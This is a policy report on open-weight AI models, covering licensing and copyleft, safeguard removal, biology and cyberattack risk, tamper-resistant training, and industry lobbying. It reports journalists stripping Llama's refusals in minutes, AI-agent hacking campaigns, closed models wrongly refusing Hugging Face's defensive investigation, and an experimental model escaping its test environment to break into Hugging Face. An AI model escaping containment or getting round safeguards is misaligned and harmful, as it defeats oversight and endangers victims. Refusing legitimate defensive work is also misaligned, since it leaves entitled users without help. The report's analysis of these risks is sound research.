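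| Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss) | Keep notices and mark changed files | Yes | Only the notices carry over |
| Modified MIT (Kimi K2.5) | As MIT, but large commercial products must display the model's name | Doubtful | The display duty carries over |
| Llama licence | Separate permission for the largest companies; use policy; naming rules | No | The agreement and use policy carry over |
| RAIL (BLOOM) | No use for listed purposes | No | The prohibitions carry over |

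None of these licences requires anyone to publish an improved model, though that is the main thing the GPL would require of a distributor. They also don't bind the developer's next model.

Terms can also conflict when developers combine models. DeepSeek made smaller models by training versions of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's output, and these models are subject to the original model's licence as well as MIT. Merging a RAIL model with one under the GPL would be harder, because RAIL requires restrictions that the GPL forbids. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen but releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and the model pages don't mention the policy. Chae and colleagues argue that such a policy is incompatible with Apache's broad permissions, so it is probably advice that users may ignore.

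### Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a popular AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 and advertised it as "frontier-level coding intelligence". The announcement did not mention Kimi, the Chinese model that Composer 2 was built on. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that an outside developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours by sending Cursor's traffic through a program on a local machine that displayed each request. One request contained the Kimi model's identifier in plain text.

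Cursor then confirmed it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a vice president at the company, as saying that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the Kimi base. But the licence covered derivative works however much training the user added. Cursor had reported annualised revenue of more than $1 billion the previous November, or over $80 million a month, far above the threshold for displaying the name.

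Cursor did not necessarily break the licence. Moonshot publicly congratulated the company and said that Cursor was using Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership, according to TechCrunch's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot AI's Kimi*. An owner can agree separate terms with one customer, and these terms may have replaced the duty to display the name. Cursor did credit Kimi K2.5 in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes training the model further on a large body of data, mostly code, and then using reinforcement learning to improve its programming.

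Moonshot had asked for nothing more than its name on the screen, but Cursor's possible obligation to show it came to light only because Fynn, an outsider, saw a model label that Cursor had carelessly left visible. If Cursor had renamed the model before sending requests, Fynn would have had to infer its origin from its behaviour, which is much weaker evidence.

A stricter licence might not have made Cursor share its improvements. Cursor ran Composer 2 as a hosted service, so a licence modelled on the ordinary GPL would have required nothing unless Cursor distributed the weights. One modelled on the Affero GPL would have required Cursor to offer the new weights to every user, even though its own training accounted for three quarters of the computing. Cursor would probably have chosen another base model rather than accept that condition.

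The episode also bears on the argument about source code. Cursor changed the model a great deal even though Moonshot had published neither its training data nor its training code. For a company with plenty of money and its own data, the weights were evidently the form to start from. But Cursor could not have used them to check what Moonshot's data contained.

### Missing licence texts

Conditions that pass from one developer to the next have little effect if the licence is lost along the way. The audit by Jewitt and colleagues is the largest study of how often this happens. It started with the 1.92 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and traced links from training datasets to models, and from models to applications on GitHub. The researchers kept only complete chains, and dropped models and applications that nobody had marked as a favourite unless another model was built on them.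 This left 124,278 chains, involving 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

The main test covered the chains in which every part carried an MIT, Apache or BSD label. A licence scanner checked the files, and an item counted as compliant if it contained a copyright notice and at least 90% of the licence text.

| Item | Number checked | Had the licence text | Had both text and notice |
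|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from fifteen prominent publishers, only seven were compliant. Hugging Face lets publishers choose a licence from a menu, and most seem to do nothing more. The file search missed some texts in unusual places, but it found about 94% of texts in a trial, so the missed texts cannot explain the low compliance.

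Jewitt and colleagues warn that a model labelled "MIT" without the licence text may fall back under ordinary copyright, leaving users without permission. This seems unlikely to matter often, because a publisher who advertised a model as MIT would find it hard to sue someone for relying on the label, and might own no copyright in the weights anyway. The missing texts cause more trouble for downstream users, who cannot pass on a notice they never received.

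Even when the original had a notice, developers rarely kept it. Models kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 cases, and applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104, or 5.75%. There were probably fewer breaches than the second figure suggests. The researchers identified applications by code that loads a named model, but a program that only tells the user's computer to download a model from Hugging Face may not be distributing a copy. If it isn't, it has no notice to preserve.

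The audit could examine only the few models with a traceable history. Developers named the training data for 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face and the base model for 29.6%. A copyleft developer could not use this information to find unlicensed descendants among the 70% with no named base model.

### Proposals for copyleft on models

A developer could write a licence requiring anyone who releases a modified model to publish its weights, training code and data information. The Open Source AI Definition would allow this. The developer would have to decide when this requirement applies. If it applied only to distributing the weights, companies could avoid it by offering the model as a service, which is how Cursor offered Composer 2. If it also applied to hosting the model, the licence would cover most commercial use but also discourage it, as the Affero GPL does.

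Detection would also depend on whether a company publishes its fine-tuned model or only hosts it. If the model is published, anyone can compare its weights with the original's, and light fine-tuning usually leaves the two very close. If it is only hosted, outsiders see just the output. Chae and colleagues accept that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor how others use them. They suggest that platforms such as Hugging Face could require users to acknowledge the terms before downloading, and could remove models linked to repeated misuse. These measures might work for copies on the platform, but they can't affect copies on private servers.

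Chae and colleagues also propose rewriting the Apache licence for models. Their version would cover other legal rights besides copyright, replace the copyright notice with a model card (the page that describes a model), attach an acceptable use policy, and specify whether users may train other models on the output. Clearer terms would help honest companies. But the use policy would prevent the licence from meeting the Open Source Definition, and mentioning other rights in a licence doesn't create those rights.

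Distillation is the easiest way to avoid a model's copyleft terms. Suppose a company collects a million answers from a copyleft model and trains a new model on them. The new weights contain nothing copied from the old ones. The GPL usually does not cover a program's output, and if the answers have no human author, no one owns copyright in them. BLOOM's licence defines models trained on BLOOM's output as derivatives, and Llama's naming rule similarly covers models trained on Llama's output. Both terms would have to be enforced as contracts, and a company that got the answers through someone else's hosting service might never have agreed to either. DeepSeek expressly allows people to distil R1.

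Hatta concludes, more radically, that copyleft for AI should rest on reproducible training instead of licence terms. The idea comes from reproducible builds, in which independent people compile the same source code and check that they get exactly the same binary. A developer would list every input, including the exact training data, and make training always produce the same weights. Independent testers would repeat the training and publish their results. Hatta would also require future systems that modify themselves to log every change and remain reproducible, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to guarantee reproducibility after such changes.

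There has been some technical progress on reproducibility. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab got identical output from a Qwen model in 1,000 runs. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, their method took about 60% longer than the usual one, and another team later reduced the slowdown to about 34%. These tests involved running finished models. An earlier project exactly repeated the training of seven deep-learning models, but Hatta accepts that requiring this for a model with a trillion weights would be unrealistic for most developers. He suggests starting with small models and letting testers repeat only parts of the training of larger ones.

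Reproducible training would let others confirm that a model came from the data its developer describes, which they can't do from published weights alone. It could also expose distillation, since the developer would have to list another model's answers among the training inputs. But it doesn't give anyone permission to use or share the model. A company could let an auditor repeat its training in confidence and still keep everything closed.

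It also would not apply automatically to everyone who distributes a model, as the GPL's conditions apply to everyone who distributes a program. Hatta proposes requiring it for government purchases, defence and safety-critical medicine, where a buyer or regulator can insist on it. An advantage of this approach is that it does not depend on copyright in the weights. A government could equally require companies to publish the weights and data information as a condition of its contracts. That would be closer to copyleft, but it would apply only to companies that want to sell to the government.

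## What dangers does publishing a model's weights add?

A licence that forbids harmful uses does little to stop someone who ignores it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes that their licence expressly prohibited. Developers who want to prevent misuse therefore depend mainly on technical controls, and they lose most of these when they publish the weights. They can't undo the release, monitor how people use the model or stop users from removing its safeguards, and any filters they run on a hosted version don't apply to copies that people download.

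In 2026 Anthropic found that people had used its closed model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company banned and reported the accounts, which it could do because Claude runs under its control. Closed models are far from secure, though. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), from a panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could get past a model's safeguards about half the time.

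People can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning sometimes does this and that standard tests often miss it. For example, an archive that fine-tuned a model to translate testimony about a massacre might unknowingly make it more likely to help with violence.

### Marginal risk

Much of what a model without safeguards will tell people is already in libraries or on the internet. Researchers therefore try to measure marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a test for it with six steps, based on methods from computer security:

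1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm or defeat those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

An email filter can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, so a model that writes such messages may add less harm than it first appears. Kapoor and colleagues applied their test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of its steps.

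They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers and defenders had both used such tools for years. But they judged the risk of fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open image models let people with little skill depict a chosen victim, many of the models could run on a phone or laptop, and victims had already been harmed.

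Each release in a series can pass this test even if the series as a whole adds a large danger. Suppose each new open model scores two points higher than the last on a benchmark of dangerous skills. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the public has a model that scores twenty points higher. OpenAI's researchers gave a similar warning in their study of marginal risk, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, also wants governments to ask what Chinese models can already do, regardless of how far they are from American ones. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a developer deciding about one model, but a government writing a rule for all developers should also compare the world with all of these releases to a world without them.

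### How quickly safeguards come off

In May 2026 journalists at the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using a free tool and no specialist hardware. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that the altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. With Alice, an AI security company, the journalists also got altered models to respond to requests about biological weapons, malware and child abuse. The tool's creator said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that the problem affects all open models, and that it evaluates its own before publishing them.

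These altered models are easy to find. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by the most common technique, up from about 600 in 2024. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that a pilot of a counter-terrorism benchmark found almost no safeguards left on such models.

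The Financial Times test shows that refusals are easy to remove, but it doesn't show how much harm follows. The journalists recorded whether a model answered, and some of the answers, such as the lethal dose of a poison, are in reference books. People with harmless reasons, such as novelists or the archive's translators, may also have made many of the 13 million downloads.

Some open models refuse very little in the first place. SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test.

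Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found large differences in safeguards when it began monitoring models from fifteen developers in 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, only 40% of the models scored above 80 on one measure of safeguards, and only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 on every test. The most popular models from both families are closed. Their high scores may owe as much to their developers' investment in safety as to closed weights, since a closed model can also have weak safeguards.

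### The gap between open and closed models

Anyone can strip an open model's safeguards, and this matters more the closer open models are to closed ones in capability. The gap has narrowed. In a 2024 study cited by Özcan and colleagues, the research group Epoch AI estimated it at between 5 and 22 months, depending on the task. By November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* put it at less than a year. In April 2026 the United States government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks from several fields and found it about eight months behind the best publicly released models.

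The gap may be smaller in the fields that cause the most concern. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. In programming, Moonshot reported that its open Kimi K3 did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, though it trailed the best closed models overall. These figures come from different tests and models, so they can't show exactly how fast the gap is closing. They also leave out some closed models that developers have shared only with selected organisations.

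Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever seen. If CAISI's eight-month estimate also held for hacking, open models would reach that level around December 2026. If SaferAI's estimate is more accurate, they reached it earlier.

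### Biology

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They imagined a skilled attacker with millions of dollars for computing, who could retrain an existing model but not build one. They first trained gpt-oss to refuse almost no requests, without making it less capable. They then gave it a web browser, trained it on biology problems, and compared the result with OpenAI's closed o3 model and three open Chinese models.

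The retrained gpt-oss did better than human experts on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, where the original scored zero because it refused to answer. But it did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already did about as well as gpt-oss had before the retraining. They concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add only a little risk, which helped persuade OpenAI to go ahead.

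OpenAI didn't retrain the Chinese models in the same way, so it probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what they could already do. But all the tests were done on computers, and none measured whether a novice with the model could do the laboratory work. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI made the decision under its own rules, with no outside oversight, and that the models it used for comparison keep improving. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks, without any comparable study.

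The study is also a poor guide to the models of late 2026. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. An open model eight months behind would have reached the same level in spring 2026. SaferAI's results for GLM-5.2 make it more likely that an open model has reached that level, but they don't prove it, because a benchmark score doesn't measure how much a novice could achieve.

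People who doubt the danger mostly argue that information was never the main obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. An attacker also needs materials and practical skill, so governments could control access to those instead, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders. This argument was strong when models mostly repeated published facts, but it weakens as they learn to give advice on failed experiments, which a novice would otherwise need from an expert.

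### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's researchers had less success with hacking. They trained gpt-oss on 264 practice challenges, but it scored below o3 on every test. On simulated company networks, no model they tried completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools or stopping too early, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. These weaknesses affect any long task, so they tend to shrink as developers build better general-purpose agents.

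CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported that a China-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda used AI agents to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in the 11 days from 17 October 2026. The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence firms. The group used ARTEX, a free program that lets a language model run hacking tools and divides the work among several agents. It mostly ran ARTEX with DeepSeek, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). A person chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions.

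It isn't clear how many of these attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed in its own report that the group had been active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company told another publication that about 140 had been compromised, including cases in which it had only moderate confidence. The speed of the attacks is less doubtful. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

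The agents used familiar techniques, and some of their success depended on what the operators already had. For the attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents authentication keys from 2022 that the organisation had apparently never changed. AI seems to have added mainly speed and scale, which still matters because a small team can attack many more places at once. Earlier in the year, a lone operator's campaign with a DeepSeek model had much less effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* reports that the campaign did not fully compromise any of its intended targets.

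The share of this harm that comes from publishing weights is harder to establish. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* notes that ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Vapor Panda used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. Amazon found other ARTEX users stealing access keys to AI services and using them to pay for more hacking. Chinese groups have also used ChatGPT and Claude Code, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. DeepSeek offers its models both as downloads and as a hosted service. If Vapor Panda used the hosted service, DeepSeek could have watched for the attacks and closed the accounts, so the fault would lie in weak monitoring, not in publishing the weights.

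Attackers seem to prefer DeepSeek for reasons connected with openness. An FBI alert of 13 November, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, attributes the popularity of its models to their capability, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails" when users describe an attack as a security test. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, adds that hackers can customise them, and that Western models are also in demand but take much more effort to misuse. Without DeepSeek's models, attackers would probably have paid more and worked more slowly, but nobody has measured by how much. Price also limits their use of other open models. When TeamT5's researchers spoke, they had seen no incidents involving the more powerful Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive for hackers to run.

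ARTEX also shows that nobody can undo a release. Its developer withdrew the code on 8 October because of the misuse, but Vapor Panda began its campaign with a copy nine days later.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Users can train a model to stop refusing requests, so some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. The simplest way is to remove the relevant text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them without text related to biological threats. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. The filtered models did no worse than the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects,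 but they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

This is a serious gap, because most of the biology improvement in OpenAI's study came from giving the model a browser and removing its refusals. A model that never learned a dangerous procedure may be able to look it up and help a user apply it. How thoroughly the developer filters also matters. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago also objects that a "naive" model may not recognise when someone is using it for harm.

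Hacking material is harder to filter out of training data than dangerous biology, because hacking skills overlap with ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a flaw in a program can also identify where an attacker could get in. In late 2026 several Chinese developers nevertheless published models with reduced hacking abilities, according to Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told them that removing hacking material from training was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

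Tamper-resistant training tries to make the finished model hard to alter, without changing the training data. The developer simulates attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the weights until those attempts fail. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model trained this way withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues retested such defences and found that small changes in the attacker's method could defeat them. Researchers have also criticised tamper-resistant models for losing useful abilities, though Petropoulos and colleagues think it is far too early to give up on the approach. Published weights need a stronger defence than a hosted service, because attackers can try as often as they like in private and need to succeed only once before sharing the result.

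Modular training is meant to keep dangerous knowledge in separate parts of the model, which the developer can leave out of the published version. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed to recent work on this by his company and AE Studio, an American software firm. He says only that the method may be promising, and that tests before release should determine whether it makes a model safe enough to publish. Even if the separation works perfectly, users could teach the model the missing knowledge or connect it to a browser, as they can with filtered models.

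### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and dozens of other companies published a letter urging American policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that these models promote competition and that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They reasoned that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need similarly capable models to detect and rehearse attacks, and that outsiders can find and fix more flaws when they can study a model directly.

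Amodei answered within days in a statement that Anthropic published. He also opposed a ban, and asked instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. But he didn't accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well.

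The companies have a better case in cybersecurity. A programmer who finds a flaw can write a fix, and millions of computers can install it within days. Defenders can also examine their own code and logs, which attackers usually can't see. Kapoor and colleagues relied on this advantage when they judged the marginal risk low in 2024, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would use them. The unchanged keys at the Greek government body show how easily the assumption about use can fail.

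An intrusion at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 tested the first one. By preliminary accounts, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to investigate. According to CBS News, the safeguards on closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, wrongly flagged this work as an attack and blocked it. A commentary for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes how the staff therefore ran a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines.

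This is good evidence for the letter's claim that defenders sometimes need a model they control. The provider of a hosted model has to guess its customers' intentions, and the record of an attack can look much like preparation for one. Running the model locally also let Hugging Face keep details of the break-in to itself. But published weights were only one way to get a model that would do the work. Anthropic already gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive security work, and with similar access Hugging Face might not have needed an open model. Under such an arrangement, though, the AI company decides who qualifies, and a firm in an emergency may not have time to apply.

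The intruder was an unpublished model from a closed developer, so the incident doesn't suggest that closed models are harmless. It also can't show whether defenders gain more than attackers overall. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate one break-in, while Vapor Panda used DeepSeek's models against more than 200 organisations. But successful defence is less visible, because companies seldom announce the attacks they prevented or the flaws they fixed in time.

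None of this applies to biology. An open model might well help a team working on a vaccine, but the team would still have to test the vaccine on people, manufacture it and distribute it, which takes most of the time. Researchers who need a model with dangerous biological knowledge are also fewer and easier to identify than the people who defend computer networks, so a developer could give them access without publishing the weights. Amodei's argument depends on models replacing the skill and equipment that a biological attack has always required, and neither OpenAI's study nor SaferAI's has shown that they can. But if a published model could do this, a vaccine would still take months or years to reach people, and nobody could recall the weights in the meantime.

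## Do open models spread control or leave it with a few companies?

When Hugging Face's staff investigated the summer break-in, the developers of the closed models had already decided which requests those models would refuse. Every provider of a hosted model has some power of this kind over its customers, because it can withdraw the model, change how it behaves, raise the price or record what they send. Supporters of open weights argue that publishing a model takes these powers away from the provider, and that this matters more as companies and governments rely more on AI.

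In June 2026 the American government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds, according to *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). The commentator aicentral writes in *The Undercut* that the model was entirely offline for 18 days. On either account, the affected customers had to wait or switch to something else. A company with its own copy of an open model could have kept using it, because nobody else could have switched it off.

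Customers who can't run a large open model themselves can rent it from one of several hosting firms. If the host raises its price or drops the model, they can use the same model through another firm. The host may see their data, but it can't set the price alone. By contrast, only Anthropic and the cloud companies it has agreements with can offer Claude, a closed model.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a political version of the argument, warning that if a handful of closed providers dominate American AI, they may shape regulation to keep out new competitors. David Friedberg, an investor, went further on the *All-In* podcast, saying that groups with the power to decide what people may see and use become tyrannical without meaning to, because they are sure they are right. He would punish people for harmful uses rather than restrict the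 software. His argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on anyone at an AI company having bad motives. But punishing people afterwards is a poor answer to the biological attacks that worry Amodei.

### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the industry's letter against a ban in his first post on X. Microsoft also published the letter, as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories claimed that when many organisations can adapt and offer advanced models, competition grows among model developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers, and costs fall. They also claimed that open weights let customers avoid depending on one provider and keep control of their data and of what they learn from using AI. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and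 defended distillation as a normal technique that general restrictions should not cover.

The letter opens with the "early open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s, who rejected the belief that software would advance only under tight company control. It presents AI as a similar choice but doesn't mention copyleft. Stallman, the best-known pioneer of that decade, wrote the GPL because he did not trust companies to go on sharing. The signatories ask for the freedom to release models but don't accept any duty to publish. Two of them, Elastic and Redis, had abandoned open source licences for a time.

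The letter began with 25 signatories. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that the number roughly doubled within a day, when OpenAI and Google joined, and reached 77 by 28 July. A later copy lists about 270, including Amazon, which was missing at first. Anthropic is not among them. CNAS (2026), the think tank that published Remler's *Red Lines*, also published a complaint that the letter never mentions China. The omission is striking because most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

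Most of the large signatories have a commercial reason to want open models. A company gains when the other things its customers need to use its product become cheaper. Nvidia sells chips, and customers who spend less on a model have more to spend on the chips that run it. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out computers, and can earn money from hosting models that others paid to train. Venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz fund startups that struggle to afford the best closed models, and DoorDash, the food delivery company, buys a lot of AI. Meta and Mistral publish open models themselves. OpenAI's reasons are less obvious, because open models compete with the closed ones it sells, though it has published gpt-oss. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists the day before the letter that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026).

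The signatories may still be right about competition, but this suggests where their enthusiasm for openness will stop. Nvidia, for example, keeps CUDA, the software programmers use to run their code on its chips, proprietary.

Two days earlier, nearly 200 startups in the newly formed Little Tech Association had made the same case in a letter to President Trump and other officials, asking them not to block Chinese open-weight models. The Next Web reports that the signatories included the privacy company Proton and Y Combinator, a startup investor that also signed Nvidia's letter. The signatories argued that a ban would raise small companies' costs and entrench a few dominant American providers, and they asked for targeted safeguards instead.

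Amodei also accepted that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control; his disagreement with the signatories was about danger. His statement is better evidence than the same one from Nvidia because his company sells closed models and would lose business to open ones.

### How American companies use open models

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees had collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. They found that companies were choosing Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as frontier models, and that no American open model could match them on both price and quality.

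Their most striking figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of the tokens in American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warned that such figures could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because OpenRouter's data excludes models that companies run on their own machines.

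The figure could also mislead in the other direction. OpenRouter attracts developers who want to compare models and prices, and its data leaves out purchases made directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp, which handles company spending, found that in July only 6.1% of the businesses in its data that spent money on AI were paying a platform that hosts open models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic's share was 43.5% and OpenAI's was 39.7%. The two figures are compatible, because a few businesses making enormous numbers of cheap requests count heavily in OpenRouter's data but barely affect Ramp's count of customers. Ramp can't see models on private machines either, so nobody knows the true share.

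The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. The gap between close competitors is much smaller. Isshiki (2026), in *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも*, added up the developers' list prices for a million tokens of input and a million of output in August 2026:

| Model | Weights | Combined price |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $5.80 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $18 |
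| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $35 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $60 |

GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 scored almost the same on the coding ranking that Isshiki used, but GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much. Kimi K3, which led that ranking, cost a little over half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Price gaps of 30 times or more come from comparing a small, cheap model with a flagship. For example, DeepSeek charges $0.14 for a million input tokens on V4 Flash, against $5 for GPT-5.5. Token prices are only a rough guide to the cost of a task, since some models use many more tokens than others to finish it. The committees did not estimate what it costs a company to run a model itself.

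The companies questioned by the congressional committees mostly use open models alongside closed ones. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, and told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" by comparison. But it told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". DoorDash uses AI to review its programmers' code. It sends the harder tasks to an American frontier model and the simpler ones to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model*. DoorDash said this arrangement worked better than its previous one and cost less.

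Other companies have replaced a closed model in part of their business. Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Claude to a model it developed from Qwen. Harvey, a legal technology firm, used to customise closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It trained a new model on top of Kimi K3 and said the new model did better than Fable 5 on complex legal tasks.

The claim about customer control holds up fairly well for companies with skilled engineers, who can move work between models and build something the company owns. The evidence on competition is weaker. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic, and both companies were still gaining business customers in July. At most, open models seem to have limited what the leading companies can charge for routine work.

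### Computing power and hosting

In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker made the best-known case against treating openness as a cure for concentrated power. They argued that even the most open AI models don't make the industry democratic, because a few companies still own the computing power, data and development tools needed to build them. Openness can even help those companies, because outsiders improve their models without pay, programmers learn their tools, and lobbyists can present a large firm's interests as those of a whole community.

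The July letter partly supports this view, since its signatories asked for public help with computing power. Most people also lack the hardware to run the largest open models. The files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, nearly fifty times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Many smaller models run on a laptop or phone, but a company that wants to use K3 must usually rent a large group of chips or pay a host to run it.

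Competition between hosts is supposed to keep the price of an open model down. That works well for GLM-5.2, because Z.ai released it under the MIT licence and any host may offer it without asking permission. Moonshot has kept more control over K3. People may download, run and fine-tune it, but a company that earns a lot from offering it as a service needs a separate agreement. In August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and was seeking up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services. Under the terms for its earlier K2.5, large companies only had to display the model's name. Even if Moonshot has no copyright in the weights, a large cloud company may well prefer to pay rather than face a legal dispute with the developer of the next version.

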